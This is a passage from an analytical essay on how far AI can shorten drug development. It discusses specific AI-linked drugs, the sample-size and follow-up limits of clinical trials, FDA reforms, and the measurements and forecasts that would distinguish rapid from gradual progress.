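An earlier drug shows that designing a molecule quickly does not guarantee success in trials. Exscientia and the Japanese company Sumitomo used AI to design DSP-1181 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and said in 2020 that this had taken less than 12 months instead of about four and a half years. The drug acted on a serotonin receptor that drug companies had known for decades, so AI helped with designing the molecule, not with choosing the target. Sumitomo dropped the drug after Phase I because the results did not meet the company's criteria.

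Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is further along than rentosertib. Takeda reported in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in Phase III. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with software from Schrödinger that relies heavily on simulating the physics of how molecules bind. Only some lists of AI drugs include it. Its target was already well known, so its success is evidence that computers can help design excellent molecules, but little evidence about whether they can help choose what to treat.

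### The cancer vaccine and who gets the credit

In August 2026 Moderna and Merck announced that a personalised cancer vaccine, intismeran autogene, had succeeded in Phase III. Many people in Silicon Valley took this as proof that AI was now discovering cancer vaccines, a conclusion that Transformer called "a huge stretch".

The vaccine is for people who have had melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, surgically removed. A laboratory compares the DNA of the patient's tumour with that of their healthy cells to find the tumour's mutations. Some of these mutations produce altered pieces of protein, called neoantigens, on the surface of the cancer cells, which the immune system can learn to recognise. Moderna then makes a strand of mRNA that carries the instructions for up to 34 of the neoantigens, so each patient gets a different vaccine.

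Machine learning chooses the neoantigens. Holen (2023), in *Advancing the Fight Against Cancer through mRNA & AI*, describes algorithms that predict which mutations are most likely to provoke an immune response. A separate algorithm schedules the manufacturing, which is complicated because every batch is for one person. Holen, who led cancer drug development at Moderna, called the vaccine a testament to the power of AI. Moderna's chief executive was just as enthusiastic when the Phase III trial succeeded, but his written announcement credited mRNA and did not mention AI (Bancel, 2026, in *IR Insights*).

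The full results came out in October. OncLive's *Adjuvant Intismeran Autogene Plus Pembrolizumab Improves RFS and DMFS in Melanoma* (2026) reports that all 1,137 patients received pembrolizumab, an established drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. Two thirds also received the vaccine, and the rest received a placebo.

| After two years | Vaccine and pembrolizumab | Placebo and pembrolizumab |
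|---|---|---|
| Alive without the cancer returning | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| Alive without the cancer spreading to distant organs | 88.5% | 80.2% |

Over the whole follow-up, the vaccine cut the rate of recurrence or death by 42%, with a plausible range of 25 to 55%. Doctors would have to treat about eight patients to spare one a recurrence or death within two years. It is too early to say whether the vaccine helps people live longer. Deaths were 23% less frequent with the vaccine, but there were so few that the difference could easily be due to chance. The treatment was still experimental in late October (Park, 2026, *A Personalized Cancer Vaccine Lowers Melanoma Recurrence by 42%*).

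This is an important result for patients, but the trial can't show how much of it is due to AI. DeepTech notes that no group received a vaccine whose neoantigens people had picked by other means. Adding such a group would have made the trial larger and more expensive, and Moderna had no commercial reason to do it. The algorithm added little if a simple rule would have chosen most of the same 34 neoantigens, but it may have determined whether the vaccine worked if the rule would have missed the few that mattered. Researchers could get part of the answer more cheaply by testing, in blood from vaccinated patients, whether immune cells respond more often to the neoantigens the algorithm ranked highest than to those a simpler rule would favour.

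The timeline is also evidence against crediting recent AI. Moderna began the first human trial in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. (Transformer dates that trial to September 2022, but a later Phase IIb trial already has five-year results.) The first trial had 16 patients, 12 with melanoma and 4 with lung cancer, and showed that the vaccine was safe and produced new immune responses, according to Mass General (2024). Phase III started in July 2023 and took three years to produce a result. The vaccine took about nine years to get from its first patient to a positive Phase III trial, even though a computer could design each patient's version.

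Faster work might have helped the patients themselves in one way, by getting the vaccine to them sooner. Half of those in the vaccine group waited more than 64 days for their first dose, partly because each vaccine had to be made to order. The vaccine made no difference to recurrences during the first six months, and after that it cut them by 58%. OncLive reports that the lead researcher blames the early lack of benefit on this wait and on the time the immune system needs to respond. Better algorithms for design and scheduling could shorten the wait, but not the time the immune system needs.

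## How far clinical trials can be shortened

Moderna's vaccine spent about nine years in human trials, and rentosertib has already spent five. Amodei thinks better drugs will make trials much shorter, while Teslo thinks better drugs alone won't shorten them much.

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei whether trials would hold back a "country of geniuses". Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei agreed, and said trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Teslo attributes a one-year forecast to Amodei in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). In the transcript Patel, not Amodei, supposes a year, though Amodei assumed about the same in his 2024 essay.

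In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says that drugs usually spend 7 to 8 years in the regulatory pipeline. He still expects drugs with larger effects to need smaller trials, but fears that the number of new candidates will overwhelm the system. He therefore wants regulators to decide now what they would require before accepting computer predictions of doses and toxicity, comparison groups built from existing data, and new surrogate endpoints.

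Teslo replies that a company can be almost sure of its drug and still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. She adds that early trials also show how a drug behaves in people, and AI needs that information to design better drugs.

### How many patients a trial needs

A trial usually compares a group that gets the drug with a group that gets a placebo or the standard treatment. Patients vary, so the two groups would differ a little even if the drug did nothing. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

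n = 15.7 / (Δ/σ)²

Δ is the drug's average benefit, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from one another. The effect size is Δ/σ. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which follows from the conventional choices of a 5% significance level and 80% power. A 5% significance level means that a drug with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant difference by luck, in either direction. With 80% power, a drug that works as well as expected has an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit.

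| Effect size | Patients per group | Side effect that could still go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | 1 in 80 patients |
| 0.5 | 63 | 1 in 20 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 1 in 6 |

Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs to a quarter, as Amodei's argument requires, but it doesn't shorten the treatment. Judging by the published ranges, rentosertib's highest dose had an effect size of about 0.6, so a trial would need about 43 patients per group to confirm it, more than twice as many as the first trial had. Each patient would still take the drug for 12 weeks, whether there were 43 per group or 250.

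The last column of the table is a problem for small trials. If a side effect affects 1 patient in 1,000, the chance that none of n treated patients has it is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 patients. A company has to treat about 3,000 people without seeing any cases before it can rule out a side effect that common with 95% confidence. By the same standard, 16 patients are too few to rule out even a side effect that affects 1 in 6.

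Doctors may accept that uncertainty for a fatal cancer, but they are unlikely to accept it for a pill that healthy people would take for decades. Regulators could approve the drug early and continue monitoring it, which specialists writing for the Petrie-Flom Center want in any case. Early approval would shift the risk from trial volunteers to the first patients who buy the drug. It would also still take at least five years to detect a harm that takes five years to appear.

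### Waiting for enough deaths

When a trial measures survival, the number of deaths matters more than the number of patients. The hazard ratio is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so 0.75 means a quarter fewer deaths over any short period. With two equal groups and the same conventions as before,

deaths needed = 31.4 / (ln hazard ratio)²

That gives about 380 deaths for a hazard ratio of 0.75 and 65 for a ratio of 0.5. The table shows the waiting times these numbers imply, assuming that everyone joins the trial on the same day and the drug starts working immediately.

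| Patients in the trial | Deaths a year without the drug | Wait if the hazard ratio is 0.75 | Wait if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 10% | 5.5 years | 11 months |
| 1,000 | About 1% | 55 years | 9 years |
| 10,000 | About 1% | 4.4 years | 10 months |

So Teslo treats the length of a trial as too independent of the drug being tested. A much better drug can cut the wait for results from years to months, at least in a disease that kills quickly. In a slower disease, a company can shorten the trial by recruiting ten times as many people, if it can afford them.

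The assumption that the drug works immediately is often wrong. Moderna's vaccine made no difference to recurrences in the first six months, so a trial that ended then would have shown no benefit from a treatment that works.

Osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle, is Teslo's best example. Researchers can test drugs for it in rats whose ovaries they have removed, because these rats lose bone much as women do after menopause. Results in these rats predict human results so well that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases, by her figures. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Trials still have to be large and long because fractures are rare even among people at high risk. A Phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

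### When confidence can replace a trial

Confidence in a drug can reduce the amount of proof needed, if regulators allow it. Since the 1960s the FDA has typically wanted two successful trials, because a single success could be luck. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach these trials. A useless drug appears beneficial by luck in 2.5% of trials (half of the 5% significance threshold), and a useful one succeeds in 80%.

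| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Useful drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 1 | 80 | 22.5 | 22% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 2 | 64 | 0.6 | 0.9% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 1 | 720 | 2.5 | 0.3% |

A positive trial result is more likely to be correct when most of the drugs being tested work. If AI raised the share that work to nine in ten, regulators could require one successful trial instead of two, and a smaller share of the medicines they approved would still be useless than today. But they would first need to know that the drugs were this reliable, and they could learn that only from a long record of trials.

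The FDA has already moved in this direction, for reasons that go beyond AI. In February 2026, then-commissioner Marty Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that one good trial plus supporting evidence would normally be enough, according to Eyewire's *FDA Officially Shifts to One Trial Standard for New Drug Approvals*. The FDA's nonbinding June draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), explains how companies can meet the legal standard this way. A note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), adds that either the single trial must be "highly persuasive" or the supporting evidence must be strong.

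The change will probably save more money than time, because companies often run the two trials at the same time. A cheaper Phase III might lead some companies to resume developing osteoporosis drugs.

The Petrie-Flom Center's contributors sensibly suggest that, as a general rule, each required study should settle a doubt that nothing cheaper can. A near copy of an existing biological drug may not need a new trial to show that it works, because laboratory tests can compare the two in great detail. But an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target never tried in people needs a full trial, even if an AI model gives a high probability that it will work. The contributors also want companies to check such models against results in patients, not just against other models.

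### Where the months go

| Part of a trial | How long it can take | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Up to 13 months in the US after the FDA's 30-day check | Simpler rules, standard contracts, AI that drafts documents |
| Recruitment | 16.3 months in 2025 | AI that finds patients, more hospitals, wider entry criteria |
| Treatment | 12 weeks in rentosertib's Phase IIa trial | A drug that acts faster |
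| Follow-up | 3 to 5 years in osteoporosis | A stronger drug, more patients, a surrogate endpoint |
| FDA review | 6 to 10 months | More reviewers, or review of data as they arrive |

The set-up figure comes from *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan by the US health department (HHS), which oversees the FDA. Much of the delay is paperwork. When a trial without federal funding runs at dozens of hospitals, the ethics committee at each one may review the same document separately. Budget negotiations between hospitals and companies can also take months. The National Cancer Institute recommends opening a hospital's part of a trial within 90 days, but some data show that it takes well over 160. AI can draft a contract in minutes, but the hospital's lawyers still have to agree to it. The FDA is considering a single ethics review for all the hospitals in a trial, which would not require AI.

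Companies also add to their own work by changing trial plans. HHS cites a study in which 45% of these changes were at least somewhat avoidable. An AI model might prevent some of the avoidable ones by checking a plan for impractical requirements before the trial begins.

AI looks more promising for recruitment. More than 70% of cancer patients are willing to join a trial, but fewer than 5% are treated in one, partly because busy doctors don't know which trials would accept them. In September 2026 the National Cancer Institute introduced TrialMatch, an AI tool that helps cancer doctors find trials for their patients (The Cancer Letter, *NCI launches AI tool to help match patients to clinical trials*, 2026). But average recruitment times rose in 2025, so by then such tools had not visibly sped up recruitment across the industry. Software also can't remove the costs that keep some patients out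 of trials, such as travel to a distant hospital.

Synthetic control groups, one of Amodei's requests, would reduce the number of people a trial must recruit. Researchers would compare treated patients with records of earlier patients instead of giving half the volunteers a placebo. For an effect size of 0.25, an ordinary trial needs about 500 people split between two groups. If old records established the untreated result exactly, about 126 treated patients would be enough.

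The earlier patients may have been sicker or had worse care. A mismatch of 0.25 standard deviations could hide the drug's whole benefit or make it appear to have one when it has none, and recruiting more patients would not fix this. The method is therefore safest for drugs with very large effects, which Amodei expects but which also need the method least.

### Surrogate endpoints

A good surrogate endpoint can shorten follow-up more than anything else. Bone density, for example, is a surrogate for fractures. Density changes in every patient, whereas most patients never break a bone during the trial. If a drug raised density by half a standard deviation, a trial would need only 63 patients per group to detect the increase.

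Researchers still had to show that drugs that raise bone density also prevent fractures. Teslo reports that qualifying bone density as an endpoint took 12 years. She blames scattered trial data, an opaque approval process and weak funding, since companies have little reason to pay to validate a surrogate endpoint that any competitor can then use. AI could help combine the trial data, but rival companies would still have to agree to share them.

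Bone density can also be a misleading surrogate for fractures, although it worked for drugs that preserved normal bone. In a trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised the density of women's spines by 35% over four years. But their spines fractured about as often as those of women on a placebo, and they had more fractures elsewhere, probably because the new bone was dense but weak.

A more deadly failure of a surrogate involved heart rhythm. People with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats. The drugs did suppress them, but they also increased deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

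To validate a surrogate, researchers need trials that measure both the early marker and the final outcome, preferably with several kinds of drug. Those trials take as long as the ones the surrogate would replace. Companies had already run them for osteoporosis, but no treatment for ageing has been shown to lengthen human life, so there is no successful trial against which to check a marker.

This circularity limits the rapid path most in ageing and degenerative brain diseases, which Amodei singles out as needing new surrogates. He also expects AI to invent entirely new forms of therapy, but a surrogate validated on old drugs may fail for a new mechanism, as bone density did for fluoride. AI could still find good markers sooner in diseases with many completed trials, and those markers would then speed up later trials of similar drugs.

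Surrogates also affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that surrogates supported about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23%. Shorter trials could therefore increase the number of treatments developed, as well as reduce the time each one takes.

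### What regulators have changed

Most of the US reforms of 2025 and 2026 concern the period before or just after the first patient enters a trial. By HHS's count, companies take an average of 380 days to go from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to applying to test a drug in people. Much of that time is taken up by the company's own work, some of which is unnecessary. Companies are unsure what the FDA wants, so they submit data on large-scale manufacturing that a small safety trial doesn't require.

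The FDA says that companies could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only what an early trial needs. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) cautions that this saving is a policy objective that has not yet been demonstrated. Even if every company saved that much, a 13-year development process would be only 4 to 8% shorter.

The FDA began a related pilot on September 15 (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Companies will prepare applications with help from hospitals and other research institutions, and the FDA will review each part as it is finished. The institutions can start ethics reviews and contracts in the meantime. Companies had until October 30 to apply, so there are no results yet.

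The FDA has also begun to meet some of Amodei's requests. A draft guideline describes how to use computer models to choose the first human dose of certain drugs while relying less on animal tests. A rule issued in September 2026 recognises scientifically valid alternatives to animal testing, without lowering the standard of evidence. Drafts from December 2025 onwards would reduce animal studies for antibodies and some cancer drugs. These measures make it easier to begin a trial, but they don't shorten the wait for patients' outcomes.

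The FDA is also experimenting with ways to shorten the gaps between trials. In April 2026 it announced that AstraZeneca and Amgen would report safety signals and results from two cancer trials while the trials were still running. It had already received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial. If reviewers see results as they arrive, a drug could move from one phase to the next with little or no pause, which would save time without requiring a better drug.

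The FDA has proposed a pilot program for using AI in early-phase trials. *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026, docket FDA-2026-N-4390) lists possible uses, including recruitment, dose selection, safety monitoring and endpoint validation. In it, the FDA asks how to measure success and what to compare the AI-assisted trials with. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* that companies and academics asked the agency to explain its aims and set specific metrics.

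Within a year or two, the FDA could count the days saved in recruitment. It also asks how to tell whether better early decisions reduce failures in late trials. Fewer late failures would be far more valuable, but finding out would take most of a decade.

### Faster starts in Australia and China

In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trials. HHS reports that a trial there can begin within 70 days of the final plan. Teslo estimates, from informal interviews with industry leaders, that trials start about twice as fast there as in the US. China requires companies to commit to starting within 12 weeks of applying. For some advanced treatments, it also lets researchers begin trials themselves, though HHS says this involves some trade-offs in oversight and quality control.

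In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, Mikhail writes that Phase I trials take up to two years in the US and nine months in China. Mikhail, who runs the FDA centre for vaccines and other biological products, is arguing for reform, and he compares a slow American trial with what may be a typical Chinese one. Still, if each early trial taught researchers how to design the next drug, a team could complete 13 rounds in ten years at nine months each, compared with 5 at two years each. The extra rounds would also help AI by adding the human data that Teslo says it lacks.

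### The fastest plausible route

Suppose a drug benefits from all of these speedups. Phase I takes nine months, as in China, and the main trial starts as quickly as one in Australia. Recruiting 1,000 patients takes a quarter of today's average time, there is no separate Phase II, and the FDA gives the drug a priority review. The disease kills about 10% of untreated patients a year.

| Months | Drug halves the death rate | Drug cuts it by a quarter |
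|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 9 | 9 |
| Set-up | 2 | 2 |
| Recruitment | 4 | 4 |
| Treatment and follow-up | 11 | 66 |
| Review | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 32 | 87 |
| Speed-up over today's 10 years | 3.8 times | 1.4 times |

With the same efficient regulators and hospitals, the better drug exceeds the gradual path's range of 1.5 to 3, while the ordinary drug falls below it. Faster administration and stronger drugs each help much less without the other.

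Neither drug comes close to one year. Even if every part except treatment and follow-up took half as long as in this optimistic case, those parts would still take ten and a half months, leaving about six weeks of a one-year route to find out whether the drug works. Six weeks may be enough to see a change in a blood marker that regulators already trust, but very few cancers would produce 65 deaths among 1,000 patients in that time.

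## Measurements that would tell rapid from gradual progress

Even a strong drug for a deadly disease needs almost three years of trials on the fastest plausible route, so counting cures will do little to distinguish rapid from gradual progress before the early 2030s. Other quantities should change sooner.

A measurement is most useful if it would differ clearly between rapid and gradual progress, is available soon, and is hard to improve without doing better science. Death rates are hard to manipulate but take years to respond. A company can raise its number of drug candidates immediately, but it can do so just by being less selective. According to Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers*, the industry's candidates roughly doubled in number over the past decade while approvals stayed at about 50 a year.

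### Eight measurements, from early to late

Amodei's five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives, so the rapid path needs a starting date. Otherwise its supporters could say in 2031 that the period hadn't begun. The table assumes that powerful AI arrives by the end of 2027.

An independent check will come in December 2030, when the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) plan to ask its 339 specialists whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the rapid scenario as one in which autonomous AI researchers "can collapse years-long research timelines into days, weeks, or months".

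An asterisk marks a prediction that comes from a forecast or the definition of the gradual path, or that follows directly from one of these. The author chose the other thresholds.

| Measurement | Latest reading | Rapid, 2028 | Gradual, 2028 | Rapid, 2031 | Gradual, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cell model's score on untested interventions | 0.44 (2026) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Broadly useful new techniques a year | About 1 (Amodei's estimate) | 3 | 1 | 10* | 1.5 to 3* |
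| Drug tests on proteins that had no structure before AlphaFold, relative to other proteins | No clear rise by 2024 | Up 25% | Up less than 10% | Doubled | Up 15 to 40% |
| Time from target to first human trial | About 4 years | 2 years | 3 years | Under 1 year | 2 years* |
| Phase II success of AI-discovered drugs | 4 of 10 (28% for all drugs) | 45% | 30% | 60% | 30 to 35%* |
| Median time from first human trial to approval | 10 years (2025) | 9.5 years | 10 years | 7 years | 9 years* |
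| First-in-class approvals a year in the US | 50 approvals of all kinds (2024) | No change | No change | Doubled | Up by less than a fifth |
| Death rates from major diseases | Decline slowed in 2010–2019 | No visible change | No visible change | Falling twice as fast | No visible change |

The cell model score comes from the Arc Institute's contest, where 1 means the model's predictions are as good as repeating the experiment. At 0.9, researchers could skip many experiments of that type. The scores are comparable only if the institute keeps the task and the scoring the same and tests the models on new hidden data each year. It changed the task and the scoring between its first two contests.

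The count of new techniques could be the most informative of the eight measurements, because the expected count differs so much between the two paths. If techniques appear independently, at an average of ten a year on the rapid path and three on the gradual path, a year with eight new techniques would be about 14 times as likely on the rapid path as on the gradual one. A year with three would be about 30 times as likely on the gradual path.

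The difficulty is deciding which techniques count as broadly useful. One workable rule would be to count a technique if at least 50 laboratories unconnected with its inventors publish work using it within two years. This would delay the measurement, but press releases couldn't affect the result.

Data on drug tests of previously unsolved proteins also become available early. The gradual path's range for 2031 is based on the assumption that these tests will catch up with the 15 to 40% increase in basic research that Hill and Stein found.

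The time from choosing a target to the first human trial is a weaker measurement. Narasimhan already expects AI to cut this time from about four years to two, so only a typical time well below two years would be evidence of rapid progress. Companies can also make the time look shorter by measuring from a later point, for example when they begin designing molecules instead of when they chose the target.

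Changes in clinical development time should be tracked using a single source, because published figures differ. OpenAI gives a median of 8.3 years for innovative drugs, while IQVIA's median for 2025 is 10 years. Murphy and colleagues cite an average of 10.5 years, which an industry group calculated from trials between 2011 and 2020. Comparing an old figure from one source with a new figure from another could suggest a saving of two years that was only due to the change of source.

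The median also changes slowly because it is calculated from drugs that entered trials about a decade earlier. An earlier sign would be how many of the drugs that enter trials in 2027 have a Phase II result by 2030.

A first-in-class drug is the first approved drug to work by a particular mechanism. Counting only these drugs leaves out new versions of old ones, but someone has to judge which mechanisms are new. The FDA's total is easier to look up. It was 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024. Nearly every drug that could win approval by 2028 is already in human trials, so neither rapid nor gradual progress is expected to change these counts by then.

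Death rates would be the last measurement to change. A study of 185 countries in *The Lancet*, summarised by the World Economic Forum (2025), found that progress against the leading causes of death slowed in the decade before the COVID pandemic. An acceleration after 2027 would therefore stand out from the trend, but distinguishing it from ordinary variation would take several years of data.

### A worked update

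Phase II success shows how much a reading should change someone's mind. Suppose the gradual path implies a success rate of 30% for AI-discovered drugs, and the rapid path implies 60%. Bayes' rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result on the rapid path / chance of the result on the gradual path)

Each success is twice as likely on the rapid path (0.6/0.3), so it doubles the odds in that path's favour. Each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. For 12 successes and 8 failures in 20 trials, the factor is

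2¹² × (4/7)⁸ ≈ 47

This favours the rapid path about 47 to 1. With 8 successes and 12 failures, the factor is

2⁸ × (4/7)¹² ≈ 0.31

This favours the gradual path about 3 to 1. Someone who gave the rapid path a 20% chance should raise it to 92% after 12 successes, or lower it to 7% after 8. Nine successes would leave the odds almost unchanged.

The existing record of 4 successes in 10 trials favours the gradual path by about 1.8 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

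The factor of 47 depends on the Phase II success rate that gradual progress implies. Narasimhan expects overall success to rise from 8% to 12% within a decade. If that rise came entirely in Phase II, the success rate there would go from 28% to 42%, and might be about 35% halfway through the decade.

| Success rate on the gradual path | 12 successes in 20 | 8 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47 to 1 for rapid | 3 to 1 for gradual |
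| 35% | 13 to 1 for rapid | 4.5 to 1 for gradual |
| 42% | 3.7 to 1 for rapid | 5 to 1 for gradual |

Twenty trials are not enough to distinguish rapid progress from this more hopeful version of the gradual path. Reaching 50 to 1 would take about 60 trials with 36 successes.

Nobody publishes a schedule for these results, but their timing can be roughly estimated. Murphy and colleagues cite an average of 3.6 years for Phase II. If a quarter of the 129 AI-enabled candidates that Haque's team counted in March 2026 were in Phase II and each took that long, about nine would finish each year. Twenty new results would be available by mid-2028, and 60 by about the end of 2032. If the number of candidates increases rapidly, as Haque expects, the total would reach 60 sooner.

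The results in 2028 will mostly test the AI of the early 2020s. If a company starts designing a drug at the end of 2026, design might take a year and a half, Phase I 2.3 years and Phase II 3.6 years, so the Phase II result would arrive in 2034. At twice that speed, it would arrive in the second half of 2030. A poor result in 2028 would therefore be evidence against the claim that AI had already learned to choose good targets, but much weaker evidence about later models.

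### What could mislead

Unreported failures could distort the Phase II count. Suppose 20 AI-discovered drugs finish Phase II and only 6 succeed, which favours the gradual path 39 to 1. If the companies announce every success but only half of the 14 failures, outsiders see 6 successes in 13 trials, which slightly favours the rapid path. To prevent this, someone should list the drugs when they enter Phase II and count any that haven't advanced after five years as failures.

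Companies may also choose easy targets first. Chu reports in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* that zasocitinib did better than the first drug approved for the same target. This is a gain for patients, but the earlier drug had already shown that the target mattered.

Suppose drugs for proven targets succeed in Phase II 50% of the time and drugs for new targets 20% of the time. A company with 80% of its drugs aimed at proven targets would have a success rate of 44%, while a company with 20% aimed at proven targets would have a rate of 26%. The difference would come from the choice of targets, not from AI. A fair comparison would measure success rates for new and proven targets separately.

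"AI-discovered" is defined so loosely that even counting such drugs is hard. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found 15 in trials and a Boston Consulting Group count of 67 at the end of 2023. Together with Haque's 129 in March 2026, these figures suggest a roughly ninefold increase in four years, but each count used its own definition and sources, so part of the increase may come from changes in what people counted. The number could rise without any change in how companies work, as older computing methods come to be called AI.

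Deals and company announcements appear long before trial results. In *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, Dubach treats Novartis's decision to give an AI partner more targets as a good sign, because Novartis's scientists had seen unpublished results. That seems reasonable, since Novartis had money at stake. But the scientists could judge only molecules and laboratory data, and most drugs fail after that stage.

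Counts of papers are even less reliable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts expected about 30% of medical papers to be "AI-engaged" in 2030, up from 3% in 2022. A paper qualifies if its abstract contains a term such as "deep neural network". A tenfold rise would show that more researchers were using or mentioning AI, but not that they were learning more about disease.

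Policy changes could shorten trials without any help from AI. The FDA's one-trial standard and simpler paperwork could help every new drug, however its developer found it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that companies will push for smaller or shorter trials, and sometimes to skip traditional effectiveness trials. If regulators agreed, development times would fall partly because regulators were accepting more uncertainty.

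The best check is to compare AI-discovered drugs with other drugs that enter trials in the same year, for similar diseases and under the same rules. If both groups speed up equally, better drug design is not the reason. AI might still have contributed if it helped recruit patients for both groups.

Health statistics can mislead in a similar way. Health Policy Watch's *Global life expectancy sees post-COVID rebound* reports that global life expectancy is back at pre-pandemic levels, at 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men. A graph starting in 2021 would show rapid progress that was mostly recovery from the pandemic. The article also quotes an expert who thinks lenacapavir, a long-acting HIV drug, could help end AIDS as a public health threat. The drug predates today's AI agents, so a fall in HIV deaths in the late 2020s would not necessarily be due to AI.

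### Public forecasts and bets

LEAP has produced the most detailed expert forecast about AI and drugs. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and 1,022 members of the public. It asked what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them.

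The median expert predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up 1.6% of these sales in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. For 2040, superforecasters predicted 45% and the public 15%. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter expecting AI-discovered drugs to make up most of the sales and another quarter expecting less than 10%.

Under the resolution rule, "recently approved" means approved in the year in question or the year before. Staff will check the FDA's list and count a drug if its developer reports at least one significant use of AI in discovering it. If they can't decide, at least five outside specialists will help. The paper's summary of the question also limits it to AI methods available after 2022, which might exclude rentosertib because it entered human trials in 2021.

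This question measures adoption more than progress. If every company used AI in 2040 but the industry still produced 50 drugs a year at the same cost, the answer could be close to 100%. A single very successful drug could also dominate the total. Murphy and colleagues cite average sales of $600 million in a drug's third year, compared with a median of $260 million. The average is higher because a few drugs sell far more than the rest.

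Forecasts of the number of drug approvals don't require a definition of AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *How many drugs will be approved by the FDA in 2035?* (2020) had a median forecast of 65.5 in December 2024, with the middle half of predictions between about 38 and 114. The median is 1.3 times the 2024 total, below even the gradual path's range. The forecasters gave less than a 2% chance of more than 1,000 approvals. However, only 19 people had taken part, and they made their forecasts before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026.

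Shorter-term questions are easier to check. In February 2026 the drug company Roche asked users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026) how many of four AI drug companies (Absci, Insilico Medicine, Isomorphic Labs and Recursion) would announce between February 9 and May 29 a first filing to test a new drug in people. Filings in Australia, China, Hong Kong and the US counted, including those made with a partner, but only if no national or supranational regulator had ever approved the drug for a trial.

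An early forecast gave a 35% chance that none of the four companies would announce a filing in those months, a 50% chance that one would, 12% that two would and 3% that three would. The expected number was therefore less than one. Companies don't have to announce their filings, so the count may miss some.

In an earlier question, Good Judgment Open (2025) asked how many drugs found with Insilico's AI the company would announce as entering an FDA-registered Phase III trial by September 30, 2025. The answer was presumably zero, because Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, entered Phase III on July 7, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

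Small differences in the rules matter a great deal on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money. The market *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure* stood at 55% in December 2025. It resolves as yes only if the FDA approves, before 2030, a complete cure for a serious disease that affects at least a million people and previously had no cure. The cure must work in more than half of cases, and patients must not need it continuously.

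These medical conditions are strict, but the company only has to credit AI with key steps in the discovery or with steps in the treatment. At current trial speeds, nearly any drug that could qualify is already being tested in people, so 55% looks too high.

Manifold's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* has a much stricter definition and covers approvals up to December 31, 2030. AI must have designed the molecule, so a drug doesn't count if AI only found its target. This makes the market easier to judge, but it leaves out target discovery, the contribution that could matter most for Phase II.

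Another market, Manifold's *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?*, required AI to have done a significant part of the design and excluded old drugs with new uses. In mid-December, it still gave approval a 9% chance. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* found no AI-designed drug with full approval as of October 2026.

A clear rule doesn't help if the person judging the result ignores it. Manifold's *Will a drug designed with significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system pass* was a market on whether such a drug would pass a Phase I trial by the end of 2025. The judge resolved it as yes for GB-0895, an asthma drug, while conceding that passing Phase I "technically didn't happen". The judge relied partly on the company's confident press release and an AI model's opinion.

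The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application* asked whether, by the end of 2035, the FDA would accept an application to test a new drug in people when all the preclinical evidence came from computer studies. Forecasters gave this a 9% chance before the question closed on February 11, 2025. The FDA has since become more open to alternatives to animal tests, so the forecast may be out of date. Acceptance would be evidence of rapid progress only if the computer predictions had first proved reliable in patients.

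### What surveys expect for health

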